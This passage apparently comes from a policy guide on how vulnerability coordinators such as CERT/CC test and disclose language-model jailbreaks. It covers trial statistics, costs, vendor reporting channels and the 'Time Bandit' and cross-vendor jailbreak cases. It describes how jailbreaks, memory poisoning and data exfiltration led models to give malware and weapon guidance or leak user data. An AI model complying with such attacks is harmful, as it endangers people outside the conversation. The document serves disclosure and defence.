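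To check whether the vendor has blocked only the reported prompt, the coordinator can write ten variants of it before contacting the vendor and try each one four times on each date. If the variants succeed in 5 of 40 trials on each date, while the original falls from six successes to none, the vendor has probably blocked only the original. If the variants stop working too, the fix is probably broader, but somebody may still find a variant the coordinator missed. The coordinator should also test the model on other services that sell it, because an update may not reach all of them at once.

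The vulnerability note can give both results with their dates and say that the success rate appears to have fallen. It should call the flaw fixed only if the vendor says so, and attribute that claim to the vendor.

### Open weights

With an open-weight model, the coordinator can keep the version that the reporter tested. It downloads the files, records their checksum (a short code that changes if the files do), and saves the software and settings. If the vendor later announces a fix, the coordinator can run the old and new versions side by side, with the same prompts and date, as often as it likes. Any difference comes from the new version. The coordinator should make the copy early, since a vendor can update or withdraw an open model too. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) recommends noting when and where the files came from and storing a copy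 that others can use, if the licence allows it.

This works only if the coordinator, or someone it trusts, runs the files. Of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found in 2025, 34 were at companies hosting open-weight models, so another company's server may not be running the published weights even if it uses the model's name. A saved copy also lacks the system instructions and classifiers that a company adds to its own service. If the reporter found the flaw in that service, a test of the saved copy may show a flaw that the service blocks, or miss one that the instructions or classifiers cause.

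## Access to models, computing power and vendor contacts

A coordinator that keeps and tests a copy of an open-weight model needs a machine large enough to run it. Testing a hosted model requires an account, money to pay for each answer, and permission to send prompts that the vendor's rules may forbid. In both cases, the coordinator also needs a contact at the vendor who will read the report. CERT/CC has handled AI cases for several years and has described some of the difficulties.

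### CERT/CC's AI team

The Software Engineering Institute, CERT/CC's parent organisation, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) in 2023. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, it started work in August and was fully operational by October. The magazine says the team focuses on AI systems that matter to defence and national security organisations. The founding announcement, Carnegie Mellon University's *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, also includes commercial and consumer systems, and directs people who find AI flaws to CERT/CC's ordinary web form.

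The team includes system administrators, network engineers, machine-learning specialists and threat-intelligence researchers. Its leader must be able to explain technical matters to the people affected. The team calls in outside experts when a case needs them. Many smaller CSIRTs have administrators and network engineers but probably no machine-learning specialist.

Two of its leaders, Lauren McIlvenny and Gregory Touhill, presented their lessons at a security conference in 2024. They said the complexity of AI systems makes it harder to sort and diagnose reports, and tools for identifying flaws "aren't there yet". They also argued that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities, so existing security processes should evolve to cover them.

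CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* goes into more detail. CERT/CC first drew up this list after a 2014–2015 study of internet-connected devices and later extended it to AI. Several of the difficulties affect testing:

- An analyst can see what goes into an AI system and what comes out, but even its developers may struggle to interpret what happens inside. If another company runs the system, the analyst has still less to examine.
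- AI often runs on GPUs or other specialised chips, while a typical analyst knows the processors in ordinary computers.
- Many AI systems have only an API and no screen for a person to use, so simply sending input can take work.
- Analysts have fewer and weaker security tools for AI than for ordinary software.

A model's opacity matters less when a coordinator only wants to reproduce a jailbreak, because an analyst can count how often the model complies without knowing why. Opacity becomes a problem when the analyst has to explain a failed test or check whether a fix addresses the cause.

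CERT/CC also finds that many new vendors are not ready to receive reports from outsiders. Some are too small to have a response team, and others are expert in another field but new to internet security. The disclosure process surprises many of them, and CERT/CC compares their reactions to the stages of grief. With AI, the parties may also disagree about what "fixing" a flaw means. The list gives no estimate of how many trials an AI case takes or how much computing power it needs.

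No national CSIRT appears to have published instructions for reproducing a model flaw. *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Bean, 2026) outlines the process at Idaho National Laboratory, whose disclosure team supports CISA. Staff collect reports, check old cases and CVE entries to confirm the flaw is new, open a case, and connect the vendor with the reporter. CISA and the US National Security Agency have also issued guidance with agencies from Japan and the Netherlands. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, it helps software makers and online services sort reports, fix flaws and assign CVE numbers. A coordinator that wants a procedure for testing models will probably have to write its own.

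### What each level of access can establish

A report of a model flaw makes claims about origin, recurrence, violation and consequence, and different kinds of access help with different claims.

| Access | What the coordinator can test | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer product, such as a chat app | Recurrence, in small numbers, under the conditions that ordinary users meet | Origin of the reporter's output; effects of hidden instructions and stored memories |
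| API | Recurrence over hundreds or thousands of trials; origin of the coordinator's own outputs | Whether the chat app behaves in the same way |
| Restricted model, open only to testers the vendor has approved | Consequence, by showing what the model can do with fewer safeguards | Whether the public can get the same result |
| Open weights | Recurrence under fixed conditions, as often as necessary | How a hosted service behaves with its own instructions and classifiers |
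| Vendor's records | Origin of the reporter's output; whether exposed data was real; how often other users met the flaw | Anything the vendor did not record |

The table omits violation because the evidence for it comes mostly from public documents. More access can help if the vendor's internal rules are more precise than its public ones.

Suppose a reporter claims that a jailbreak makes a hosted model explain how to produce a dangerous chemical. With an API account, the coordinator can show that the model keeps answering. A chemist can then judge whether the answer would work. If it wouldn't, the jailbreak may have spoiled the answer, or the model may not know the method. Testing a restricted-access version without the usual safeguards would help to show which. If that version gives the same useless answer to a plain request, the jailbreak probably gives an attacker very little, at least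 until a more capable model arrives.

Vendors give restricted access to outsiders they choose. For example, Adam Gleave's non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading vendors before release. A coordinator that obtains such access should check whether the contract lets it publish results the vendor dislikes. The access may reveal more about a flaw than an ordinary account would, but the contract may restrict what the coordinator can tell the public.

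The coordinator can start most cases with the product the reporter used. For a chat app, a few conversations in the app may be enough to establish whether the flaw exists. If the API shows the same behaviour, the coordinator can then use it to run more tests.

### Permission and dangerous outputs

Testing a jailbreak usually means asking a model for something its vendor forbids. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) points out that this breaks the vendor's usage policies. A coordinator that opens an ordinary account accepts the same terms as any other customer. Many disclosure programmes include a "safe harbour", a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the programme's rules. But if the programme excludes jailbreaks, the promise may not cover someone who tests one.

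The vendor may also suspend the account. Three hundred nearly identical requests for weapon instructions look like an attack, and an automated monitor has no information showing that a CSIRT sent them. If the vendor suspends the account after 120 failed trials, the coordinator has ruled out success rates above about 2.5 percent. It should report those 120 trials and not count the other 180 as failures. If the vendor instead tightens the account's safeguards without suspending it, later trials run under different conditions from earlier ones, and the coordinator is less likely to notice.

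Asking for permission first warns the vendor that a test is coming, and the vendor could then change the model or treat the coordinator's accounts differently. A written agreement made before any report arrives avoids most of this problem. It could allow the coordinator to test the vendor's public products at any time, from accounts of its own choosing, and publish the results after the embargo. Without such an agreement, the coordinator's lawyers should decide whether it can test before contacting the vendor. Opening new accounts to get around a suspension would be much harder to defend.

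If a jailbreak works in 30 percent of trials, 300 trials will leave the coordinator with about 90 sets of dangerous instructions. For the most dangerous subjects, the coordinator can stop after one or two successes and accept a less exact estimate of the success rate.

The coordinator can also set a low limit on answer length, so that the model can refuse or begin complying but cannot finish. This prevents most of the dangerous text from being generated. However, a model may start to comply and refuse later, or a classifier may stop a longer answer halfway, so these trials do not measure how often an attacker would get a complete answer. To assess the consequences, a specialist has to read at least one full output, which the coordinator should encrypt and show to as few people as possible. When it contacts the vendor, the coordinator can send the response's identification number instead of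 the text.

### What 300 or 3,000 trials cost

If every trial fails, 300 trials rule out success rates above 1 percent and 3,000 rule out rates above 0.1 percent. Vendors usually charge separately for the tokens a customer sends and the tokens the model writes, including any reasoning. The cost of a test is therefore:

number of trials × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

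The estimates below assume $5 per million input tokens, $25 per million output tokens, and $24 an hour for a rented machine with eight GPUs. These are round figures for illustration, and a coordinator should replace them with current prices.

| Test | One trial | 300 trials | 3,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt through an API | $0.04 | $12 | $120 |
| Long agent task through an API | $8.70 | $2,610 | $26,100 |
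| Short prompt on a large open-weight model, many trials at once | Mostly set-up | $99 | $126 |
| Short prompt on a large open-weight model, one trial at a time | Mostly set-up | $156 | $696 |

The short prompt has 500 tokens, and the model writes 1,500 in reply. At these prices, even 3,000 trials cost less than many teams pay for a day of an analyst's time. The coordinator could check whether a jailbreak also works on seven other vendors' models by running 300 trials on each of the eight models, including the original, for about $96 in total.

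An agent task costs far more because the software sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. Suppose the task has 40 steps. The first input is 2,000 tokens, and each later one is 2,000 tokens longer than the last. The inputs add up to 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 1.64 million tokens, which cost $8.20. The model also writes 500 tokens at each step, which adds $0.50 in total. With 80 steps, the inputs would cost almost four times as much. Some vendors discount text that their servers have already processed. If the repeated text cost a tenth of the normal price, one 40-step trial would cost about $1.70, and 3,000 trials would cost about $5,000.

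For the open-weight model, the estimates include four hours to download the files and set up the software, at $96. They assume the machine generates 1,000 tokens per second when it runs many trials together and 50 when it runs one at a time. The slower method keeps the batch size constant, which removes one cause of variation. A model that doesn't fit on eight GPUs needs a second machine, which roughly doubles the bill. The coordinator doesn't have to buy hardware, but somebody on the team has to know how to run the model.

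Confirming a common flaw costs much less than ruling out a rare one. If an agent misbehaves in 30 percent of trials, reproducing the misbehavior takes 3.3 trials on average and costs about $29. Ruling out a misbehavior rate above 1 percent costs $2,610. The coordinator can therefore begin with 10 or 20 trials and pay for hundreds only if none of them reproduces the flaw and the flaw would be serious.

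For short prompts, staff time costs more than the model. At one minute per output, a person needs 5 hours to read 300 answers and 50 hours to read 3,000. Some jailbreaks take several messages, each adapted to the model's last answer. If an analyst has to hold these conversations by hand in a chat app, at five minutes each, 3,000 trials would take 250 hours. One person working 40 hours a week would need nearly all of CERT/CC's 45-day embargo to finish them. For such a report, a coordinator will usually have to run only a few dozen trials or write a program to hold the conversations through the API.

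### Which vendors accept reports

After testing a flaw, the coordinator has to find the affected vendors. This was very difficult in one of CERT/CC's first AI cases, a weakness shared by a whole class of machine-learning systems. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) explains that nobody had a list of which products used which algorithms, so there was no easy way to notify the vendors. A similar problem exists today when hundreds of companies build products on the same model. McIlvenny adds in Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* (2026) that a reporter may find a problem in one model without checking whether other vendors are affected. CERT/CC and AISIRT now review AI reports together, including those from a reporting tool called FLARE-AI, and McIlvenny expects to examine flaws across platforms.

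The vendor of a well-known chatbot is easy to identify but may have no suitable channel for receiving the report. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors drawn from nine product lists by Gartner, a market research firm. They searched the companies' websites, bug-bounty platforms, and the standard file that websites use to publish security contacts. They found a policy or contact page for 168 companies. The other 96, or 36 percent, had no public channel for reporting any kind of vulnerability.

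Only 48 of the vendors mentioned AI flaws. Piao and colleagues divided their policies into 422 passages and labelled each by subject. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely. The researchers also used archived pages to follow changes up to August 2025. They placed the 264 vendors in three groups:

| Group | Vendors | Share | What the policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
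| Proactive | 46 | 17% | Explains which AI reports the vendor accepts, or gives a separate channel for them |
| Silent | 115 | 44% | Accepts security reports but does not mention AI flaws |
| Restrictive | 103 | 39% | Excludes AI flaws, or does not exist |

"Restrictive" is a slightly misleading name, because nearly all the vendors in that group had no reporting channel and had not necessarily decided against accepting reports of AI flaws. Companies that make general-purpose models did better than the rest. About half mentioned AI flaws, and only 8 percent had no channel. Piao and colleagues repeat the main figures in a 2026 poster on the study.

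Most policies didn't mention jailbreaks. Of the 11 that did, three accepted them and eight excluded them, which is too small a sample for a reliable acceptance rate. By contrast, ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, while all nine that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it. A reporter who can show that a jailbreak exposes another customer's data is therefore much more likely to have the report considered than one who shows only that the model wrote something forbidden.

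Some of the vendors' reasons for excluding AI flaws relate to the coordinator's work of confirming reports. Five vendors cited a lack of reproducibility. Meta, for example, excluded problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". Eight wanted clearer evidence of impact, and seven said the behaviour was what they expected from the model. But four of the nine vendors that did most to encourage AI reports made exceptions for flaws with good evidence of reproducibility or a strong demonstration. A coordinator's record of reproducing a flaw in 12 of 40 trials might therefore get a vendor to consider a report that it would otherwise reject.

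Safe-harbour clauses appeared in 67 percent of the policies that mentioned AI and 18 percent of the others. Policies that mentioned AI were also about twice as likely to promise a response time. These figures describe what vendors wrote, so they can't show whether vendors kept their promises.

### Reporting a jailbreak in 2026

Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the channels at five large vendors in August 2026. They write partly from experience, since Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks and Gleave's organisation tests models for vendors. Both argue for a new independent body to handle such reports, so they are not neutral about the present system, but readers can check most of what they say about the programmes' rules.

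| Vendor | Route for a jailbreak report | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Bounty for jailbreaks that concern chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Approved participants only, with a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic, weapons | A similar bounty | Approved participants only; no disclosure without Anthropic's consent |
| Anthropic, cyberattacks | A programme for Fable 5 that anyone can use | No payment; reporters agree the publication date with Anthropic |
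| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | No suitable place to describe the method; no promise of action |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Disclosure programme excludes jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | An email address | Bounty programme excludes flaws in the model |

Reports sent to the SpaceXAI email address may not get a useful reply. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, one that works on many kinds of harmful request. The report included screenshots and redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated response.

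According to Piao and colleagues, Google's policy excludes jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google also excludes them because it believes that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and that its in-product reporting tools suit them better than a disclosure programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree because some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks when given a few examples.

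The argument about a user's own session makes sense for a rude answer, which harms nobody else, but is much weaker for weapon instructions, whose victims would be outside the conversation. The argument about slow fixes may be right for some jailbreaks, but it is a better reason for a longer embargo than for having no channel. Even if Google can't remove the weakness soon, it can learn which method works and watch for people using it. A feedback button is also a poor substitute because it attaches a complaint to one answer, while someone reporting a universal jailbreak needs to explain a method that works on many questions.

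Non-disclosure agreements may also prevent reporters who sign them from later bringing a case to a coordinator. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications, and Anthropic's weapons programme forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without Anthropic's consent, even after they have been fixed. If a jailbreak works on several vendors' models, it may also be unclear whether the reporter can warn the other vendors. A coordinator that signed such an agreement could lose its power to publish a vulnerability note, so it should contact the vendor outside the bounty programme. It should also ask the reporter early what they have signed. A vendor can do without these restrictions, as Anthropic does in its programme for cyberattack jailbreaks, which requires no such agreement and lets reporters warn other vendors.

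A coordinator needs personal contacts as well as formal channels. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that they have had to approach people they knew on the relevant teams to get attention for their findings. A coordinator that expects AI reports should find at least two such contacts at each large vendor in advance, in case one leaves. Ideally one would work on safeguards and the other on product security, because a jailbreak can easily end up being handled by neither team.

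### The "Time Bandit" case

In November 2024 David Kuszmar, a freelance security researcher, found a jailbreak in ChatGPT-4o that he called "Time Bandit". It placed the conversation in an earlier historical period and exploited the model's confusion about time to get answers on forbidden subjects. When Kuszmar tried to tell OpenAI, the company referred him to the bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, according to heise online's *ChatGPT*, which is based on reporting by the news site BleepingComputer. But OpenAI had excluded jailbreaks from its bounty programme, according to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, so the programme would not accept his report.

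Kuszmar also approached several US authorities, including the FBI, without success. BleepingComputer then helped with another attempt to reach OpenAI. When that failed, Kuszmar reported the jailbreak to CERT/CC through VINCE, and CERT/CC reached OpenAI. CERT/CC's vulnerability note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), gives 16 December 2024 as the date of notification. CERT/CC published it on 30 January 2025, 45 days later.

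CERT/CC tested the jailbreak itself. "Several times in a row", ChatGPT removed the analyst's prompt and displayed a notice that it violated the usage policies, but then answered it anyway. One version of the jailbreak worked without logging in, while another used ChatGPT's search function and required an account. The analysts had more success when the jailbreak used historical periods in the 1800s and 1900s.

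This is good evidence for two of the four claims. A run of successes shows that the behaviour recurred. If "several" meant five successes, and the analysts did not select the run after seeing the results, the success rate would be above 55 percent with 95 percent confidence. If it meant three, the rate would be above 37 percent. The removal notice is evidence of a violation, because OpenAI's service had marked the prompt as forbidden and still supplied an answer.

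The note also doesn't give the number of trials, the failures or the dates of the tests, or explain how CERT/CC knew which model had answered. A later tester would therefore find it hard to tell from the note whether the success rate had changed. The note warns that criminals could use the jailbreak to produce phishing emails and malware in bulk, but it doesn't report that a specialist assessed any of the outputs.

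BleepingComputer reproduced the jailbreak independently. SC Media reports that BleepingComputer's journalists got ChatGPT to give detailed instructions and code for malware, supposedly for a programmer in 1789. Like CERT/CC, they saw ChatGPT remove the prompts but still respond. Because two separate tests agreed, a mistake in the set-up is unlikely. Under CERT/CC's credibility rule, its own confirmation was enough without OpenAI's.

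According to the note, OpenAI had "mitigated" the vulnerability. An OpenAI spokesperson thanked CERT/CC for disclosing the findings and said the company was constantly working to make its models safer against jailbreaks, but did not say what it had changed or when. SC Media reports that BleepingComputer still found the jailbreak working on the morning of publication, and heise online adds that it needed a few extra tricks after OpenAI's response. OpenAI may have made the jailbreak harder to use without stopping it. That would fit the word "mitigated", but readers might have understood it differently. A second, dated series of tests shortly before publication could have shown how much had changed.

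The note lists OpenAI's status as "Unknown", followed by the standard sentence that CERT/CC has received no statement from the vendor, although the spokesperson's words appear higher on the same page. The status is also surprising because CERT/CC's older guidance accepts first-hand knowledge as grounds for "Affected", and CERT/CC had seen the jailbreak work. CERT/CC may have left the status for OpenAI to set. A reader who looks only at the vendor table would not learn that CERT/CC had confirmed the flaw.

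Software that reads the note gets even less information. In July 2026, CERT/CC reissued a machine-readable version in a format that supports only the headings "known affected" and "known not affected", and that version lists no product under either.

### Two jailbreaks on eight services

Three months after the Time Bandit note, CERT/CC published a note on two jailbreaks that worked on many vendors' models with almost the same wording. Kuszmar had reported one and Jacob Liddle the other. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services affected by the first jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral AI. The second affected all of these except Meta AI. The note doesn't say whether CERT/CC ran the tests itself or relied on Kuszmar's and Liddle's reports.

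CERT/CC gave the vendors different amounts of time to respond. It notified DeepSeek, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI on 6 March 2025, 50 days before publication. It notified Meta on 18 March and X, which offered Grok, on 8 April, leaving X 17 days. The text mentions Microsoft's Copilot, but the vendor table has no entry for Microsoft.

DeepSeek is the only vendor in the table with a statement, and the only one with a status other than "Unknown". Its status for the first jailbreak is "Not Affected". DeepSeek did not deny that the jailbreak worked, but said that the model had invented the supposed internal settings and system prompt in the report's example, so no real information had leaked. It therefore considered the case a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a vulnerability in the system's architecture. The table gives the impression that DeepSeek's service was safe, even though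 the company had accepted that its model could misbehave.

The note's text says that various vendors had provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreak, but its table shows only one statement. In the machine-readable version, CERT/CC gives a product status only for DeepSeek, which it lists as "known not affected". A company that checks such files automatically would find no sign that any of the eight services had a problem.

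The statuses work reasonably well for ordinary software, where "Affected" usually means that a product contains the faulty code. A vendor that says "Not Affected" about a model flaw could mean that the behaviour doesn't occur, that it no longer occurs, or that it doesn't count as a vulnerability. A coordinator can ask the vendor which it means and publish the answer beside the status. It can also publish its own test results separately, so that readers can see them even if the vendor doesn't respond.

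## Whether to rely on the vendor's own validation

A CERT/CC note listed DeepSeek's service among those the jailbreaks worked on, but also included DeepSeek's claim to be "Not Affected". Other coordinators will face similar conflicts, because the vendor also checks the report and usually has better information than the coordinator. There is a serious argument for accepting whatever the vendor finds.

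### The argument for accepting the vendor's result

1. The vendor knows exactly which model, instructions and classifiers produced an answer, and it holds the records.
2. It can run thousands of trials without paying customer prices or risking a suspended account.
3. Only the vendor can fix a hosted model, so it has to investigate the report anyway.
4. The established rules for software already accept a vendor's confirmation.
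5. A coordinator's job is to connect the parties, not to judge between them.

A coordinator who accepted all five points would forward the report, wait, and publish the vendor's conclusion.

The most convincing argument for relying on the vendor's validation is that the vendor knows the model better. In *Mind the Gap*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues observe that people can share and inspect the faulty part of an ordinary program even if a company owns it, while AI vendors often keep both the model and its data confidential. They want an independent third party to oversee reports, but it would also have difficulty inspecting a confidential model and its data unless the vendor gave it access.

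However, a vendor may have the right records and not check them. A reviewer closed Uzonyi's report of what appeared to be another person's health data as "Not reproducible", and a broader internal review later validated the underlying issue. Similarly, a vendor that could run 3,000 trials may have a busy reviewer who tries the prompt only twice. The coordinator often hears only the verdict and can't tell how thoroughly the vendor checked.

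The need to fix flaws gives a vendor a reason to investigate a report only if the vendor thinks there may be something to fix. A reviewer who decides on first reading that a report is out of scope has no reason to reproduce the reported behavior.

The rules support relying on a vendor's validation only when the vendor confirms a flaw. CERT/CC lets an analyst treat a report as credible once the vendor confirms it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which govern the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, other participants should agree when a vendor determines that its product has a vulnerability. Neither set of rules calls for agreement when the vendor determines that it doesn't.

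European law gives some support to the point about the coordinator's job, since its list of a coordinator's tasks does not include checking whether reports are true. A small CSIRT with no machine-learning staff could reasonably skip that check. But a coordinator that publishes a note has to write something about each vendor, and many readers will take an unchallenged denial as the coordinator's own finding. In the "Time Bandit" case, CERT/CC connected the parties and also tested the jailbreak itself.

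### The vendor's interests

Vendors like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing, so a successful universal jailbreak embarrasses them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this gives vendors a reason to understate how serious a report is. In the experience of Gleave's organisation, vendors listen but dispute how serious the reports are, set their own timetable for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

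Reporters have interests too, as open-source maintainers described in interviews for *A Deep Dive Into How Open-Source Project Maintainers Review and Resolve Bug Bounty Reports* (2024). One said that reports were "almost guaranteed to be high severity" because people ticked every maximum in the hope of a larger reward or a CVE identifier. A vendor that lowers a reporter's rating may be correcting an exaggeration. The lower rating alone doesn't show which of them is distorting the facts, so the coordinator has to look at the reasons.

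Vendors may also fear lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars' warning that a company may avoid documenting its model's risks because the record "might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". They infer that a vendor has a motive to leave a jailbreak report unanswered. As evidence that vendors worry about liability, they mention that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from advanced AI, though it later retreated from that position. None of this shows that OpenAI or any other vendor ignored a report for legal reasons.

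Silence may not protect the vendor, because the reporter keeps a copy of the message and a vendor that ignored a warning could look worse in court than one that investigated. A dated notice from a coordinator makes it even harder for the vendor to claim ignorance. Fear of liability therefore explains silence towards a lone reporter better than it explains a false denial to a CSIRT.

OpenAI and Anthropic also judge reports to their weapons bounties by rubrics that reporters cannot see, so neither the reporter nor a coordinator can check whether the vendor applied its own standard. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask vendors to publish only enough detail for a specialist to judge a submission. A vendor could object that a detailed public rubric would tell attackers which answers are worth having, but Anthropic has already published a severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave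 also propose that an independent expert hear appeals. A vendor could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics.

Confidentiality terms make the vendor's mistakes harder to discover. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing too early could give criminals a working jailbreak, but an embargo of a few months deals with that risk. Anthropic's weapons programme goes further and requires consent for disclosure even after a fix. If a vendor wrongly rejects a report under such terms, the person with the best evidence may be unable to show it to a coordinator.

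### The harm of a false report

The best argument for deferring to vendors is that a mistaken public report can do damage. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool with roughly thirty billion installations. In his 2026 blog post *a CVE dispute*, he explains that whenever his project publishes a vulnerability identifier, security teams around the world check and update their systems. In *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023), he describes how MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE database, refused his request to withdraw an entry for something he did not consider a security problem.

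Outsiders can misjudge severity as well. Stenberg (2024) complained in *Daniel's week* that CISA had scored a curl flaw 9.1 out of 10 (critical) days after the project had rated it low. News sites then reported the score.

According to JFrog's *Vulnerability or Not a Vulnerability?* (2026), the maintainer of "ip", a small JavaScript package, called the security impact of a supposedly critical flaw "rather dubious" and archived the project because of the incident. But users then described situations in which the bug could cause real harm, and some gave examples of software that it would expose to attack. The maintainer knew the code best but not everything that other people had built with it, and the vendor of a general-purpose model is in much the same position.

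A false report about a hosted model gives customers no update to install, but it may lead some of them to stop using the model. It may also lead the vendor to make its classifiers stricter and block more harmless requests. The coordinator can still contradict the vendor, but it should therefore have good evidence of its own first, and should publish its trial counts so that the vendor can challenge them.

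### Why a confirmation is stronger evidence than a denial

A vendor that confirms a flaw usually acts against its own interest, because it takes on work and bad publicity and sometimes has to pay a reward. A denial carries little risk for the vendor unless somebody later proves it wrong. A coordinator can therefore trust a confirmation even from a vendor it considers evasive, but the reliability of a denial depends heavily on how honest and careful the vendor is.

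Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a coordinator judges from the text of a report that it has a 60% chance of being true. Of 1,000 such reports, 600 would be true and 400 false. Suppose also that the vendor confirms 80% of true reports and mistakenly confirms 2% of false ones.

- It confirms 480 true reports and 8 false ones, so a confirmed report has a 480/488, or 98%, chance of being true.
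- It denies 120 true reports and 392 false ones, so a denied report still has a 120/512, or 23%, chance of being true.

The table repeats the calculation for less reliable vendors.

| True reports the vendor confirms | False reports it confirms | Chance the report is true after a confirmation | Chance after a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2% | 98% | 23% |
| 40% | 2% | 97% | 48% |
| 10% | 2% | 88% | 58% |
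| 40% | 10% | 86% | 50% |

If the vendor confirms only 40% of true reports instead of 80%, its confirmation is almost as strong evidence as before. But its denial lowers the probability that the report is true only from 60% to 48%, so it is barely more informative than no answer. The value of a confirmation depends more on how often the vendor confirms false reports. A vendor might do so if it pays small rewards without much checking to keep reporters happy.

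The coordinator can learn more from a few trials than from the vendor's denial. Suppose the probability that the jailbreak is real stands at 48%, and the reporter claims that it works in 10% of attempts. If the coordinator runs 30 independent trials and all fail, the probability falls to about 4%, because a jailbreak with that success rate would fail 30 times in a row only 4% of the time. One genuine success would confirm that the behaviour exists, despite the vendor's denial. At the prices assumed earlier for short prompts, the 30 trials cost little more than a dollar.

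If a silent update removed the flaw before the vendor or the coordinator tested for it, the update explains both the vendor's denial and the coordinator's failed attempts to reproduce the flaw. Those results are then little evidence about whether the original report was accurate.

### What is known about vendors' mistakes

All the rates in the example are assumed. No published study seems to measure them for AI vendors, and measuring them would be hard because someone would have to find out which rejected reports were true. The public evidence consists mostly of individual cases in which a vendor reversed its decision.

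Two of these involve the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In 2024 he reported that an attacker could plant false information and instructions in ChatGPT's long-term memory of a user. OpenAI closed the report as a safety issue rather than a security one and issued a partial fix after he built a fuller demonstration, according to Schneier on Security's *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data* (2024).

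In October 2025 Rehberger told Anthropic about a way to make Claude send a user's data to an attacker. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* reports that Anthropic closed this report too, classifying it as a model safety issue. After he published his findings, the company told him that such flaws were in scope. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* quotes his update that the report "should not have been closed as out-of-scope" and that a "process hiccup" was to blame.

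Both vendors closed these reports by objecting to the category, not by disputing that the behaviour occurred. But in Uzonyi's case, the reviewer could not reproduce the behaviour. All three reports were reviewed again after the reporter persisted or went public, and nobody knows how many other reporters gave up. These cases show that a vendor's rejection can be wrong, but not how often.

A rejection can also mean several things. Google's "Won't fix" status, as reproduced in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), means that the security team decided not to track the issue as a separate security bug, possibly because the product is working as intended. A vendor that gives this answer may accept everything the reporter observed, so a coordinator would be wrong to treat it as a denial and lower its estimate that the report is accurate.

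A coordinator can gradually collect better data by recording each vendor's answers beside its own test results. If it reproduces four of the next ten flaws that a vendor denies, it will have good reason to discount that vendor's denials. It should choose which cases to test at random or before seeing the vendor's answers. Otherwise it may test only the denials that looked suspicious.

### How much weight to give the vendor on each claim

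The vendor's records are strong evidence of which model wrote a response. The coordinator can send the vendor the response's identification number and ask which model wrote it. Such a precise question leaves little room for interpretation, and a false answer would be a lie that the vendor's own logs could later expose. A general denial is much weaker evidence. For example, Anthropic stated that Fable 5 had not produced some of Pliny's screenshots, without publishing a list of the outputs it meant. The coordinator should also ask whether the records still exist, because "we found no such response" means little if the vendor has deleted them.

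The vendor can run more trials than anyone else to measure how often a flaw recurs, but the coordinator can often check the result. It should ask for the vendor's trial counts and test conditions, because "We were unable to reproduce this" could describe two attempts on a newer model. If the vendor reports no successes but the coordinator gets three correctly graded successes in 100 trials, the behaviour exists and the remaining question is why the results differ.

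The vendor has authority over what it meant the model to do, but it also has a stake in whether a reported behavior counts as a violation. Piao and colleagues found that, among vendor policies that mention each type of vulnerability, 91 percent accept those defined by traditional security goals, but only 45 percent accept those involving harmful output and 17 percent those involving hallucination, where a model makes things up. These figures reflect what vendors are willing to handle, which is not the same as what they promised users. A coordinator can accept that a report is out of scope for a vendor's bounty and still conclude from the vendor's public documents that the model broke a stated rule.

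In assessing how serious a flaw is, the coordinator should give more weight to the vendor's records than to its judgement. The vendor's logs can show whether other users exploited the flaw or whether leaked data was real, and nobody else may be able to find this out. But a specialist should judge whether a model's output would help someone build a weapon, and the vendor has the most to lose from an unfavourable finding. If the vendor calls the harm minor, the coordinator should ask what the output was compared with and who made the comparison. An outside chemist could then challenge the reasoning even without access to the model.

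A vendor's confirmation also covers only its own products. Bieringer and colleagues point out that weaknesses in AI often aren't specific to one model, which makes it unclear who owns them. A vendor can't confirm or rule out the same jailbreak on a competitor's model.

### How the CVE Program handles a vendor's refusal

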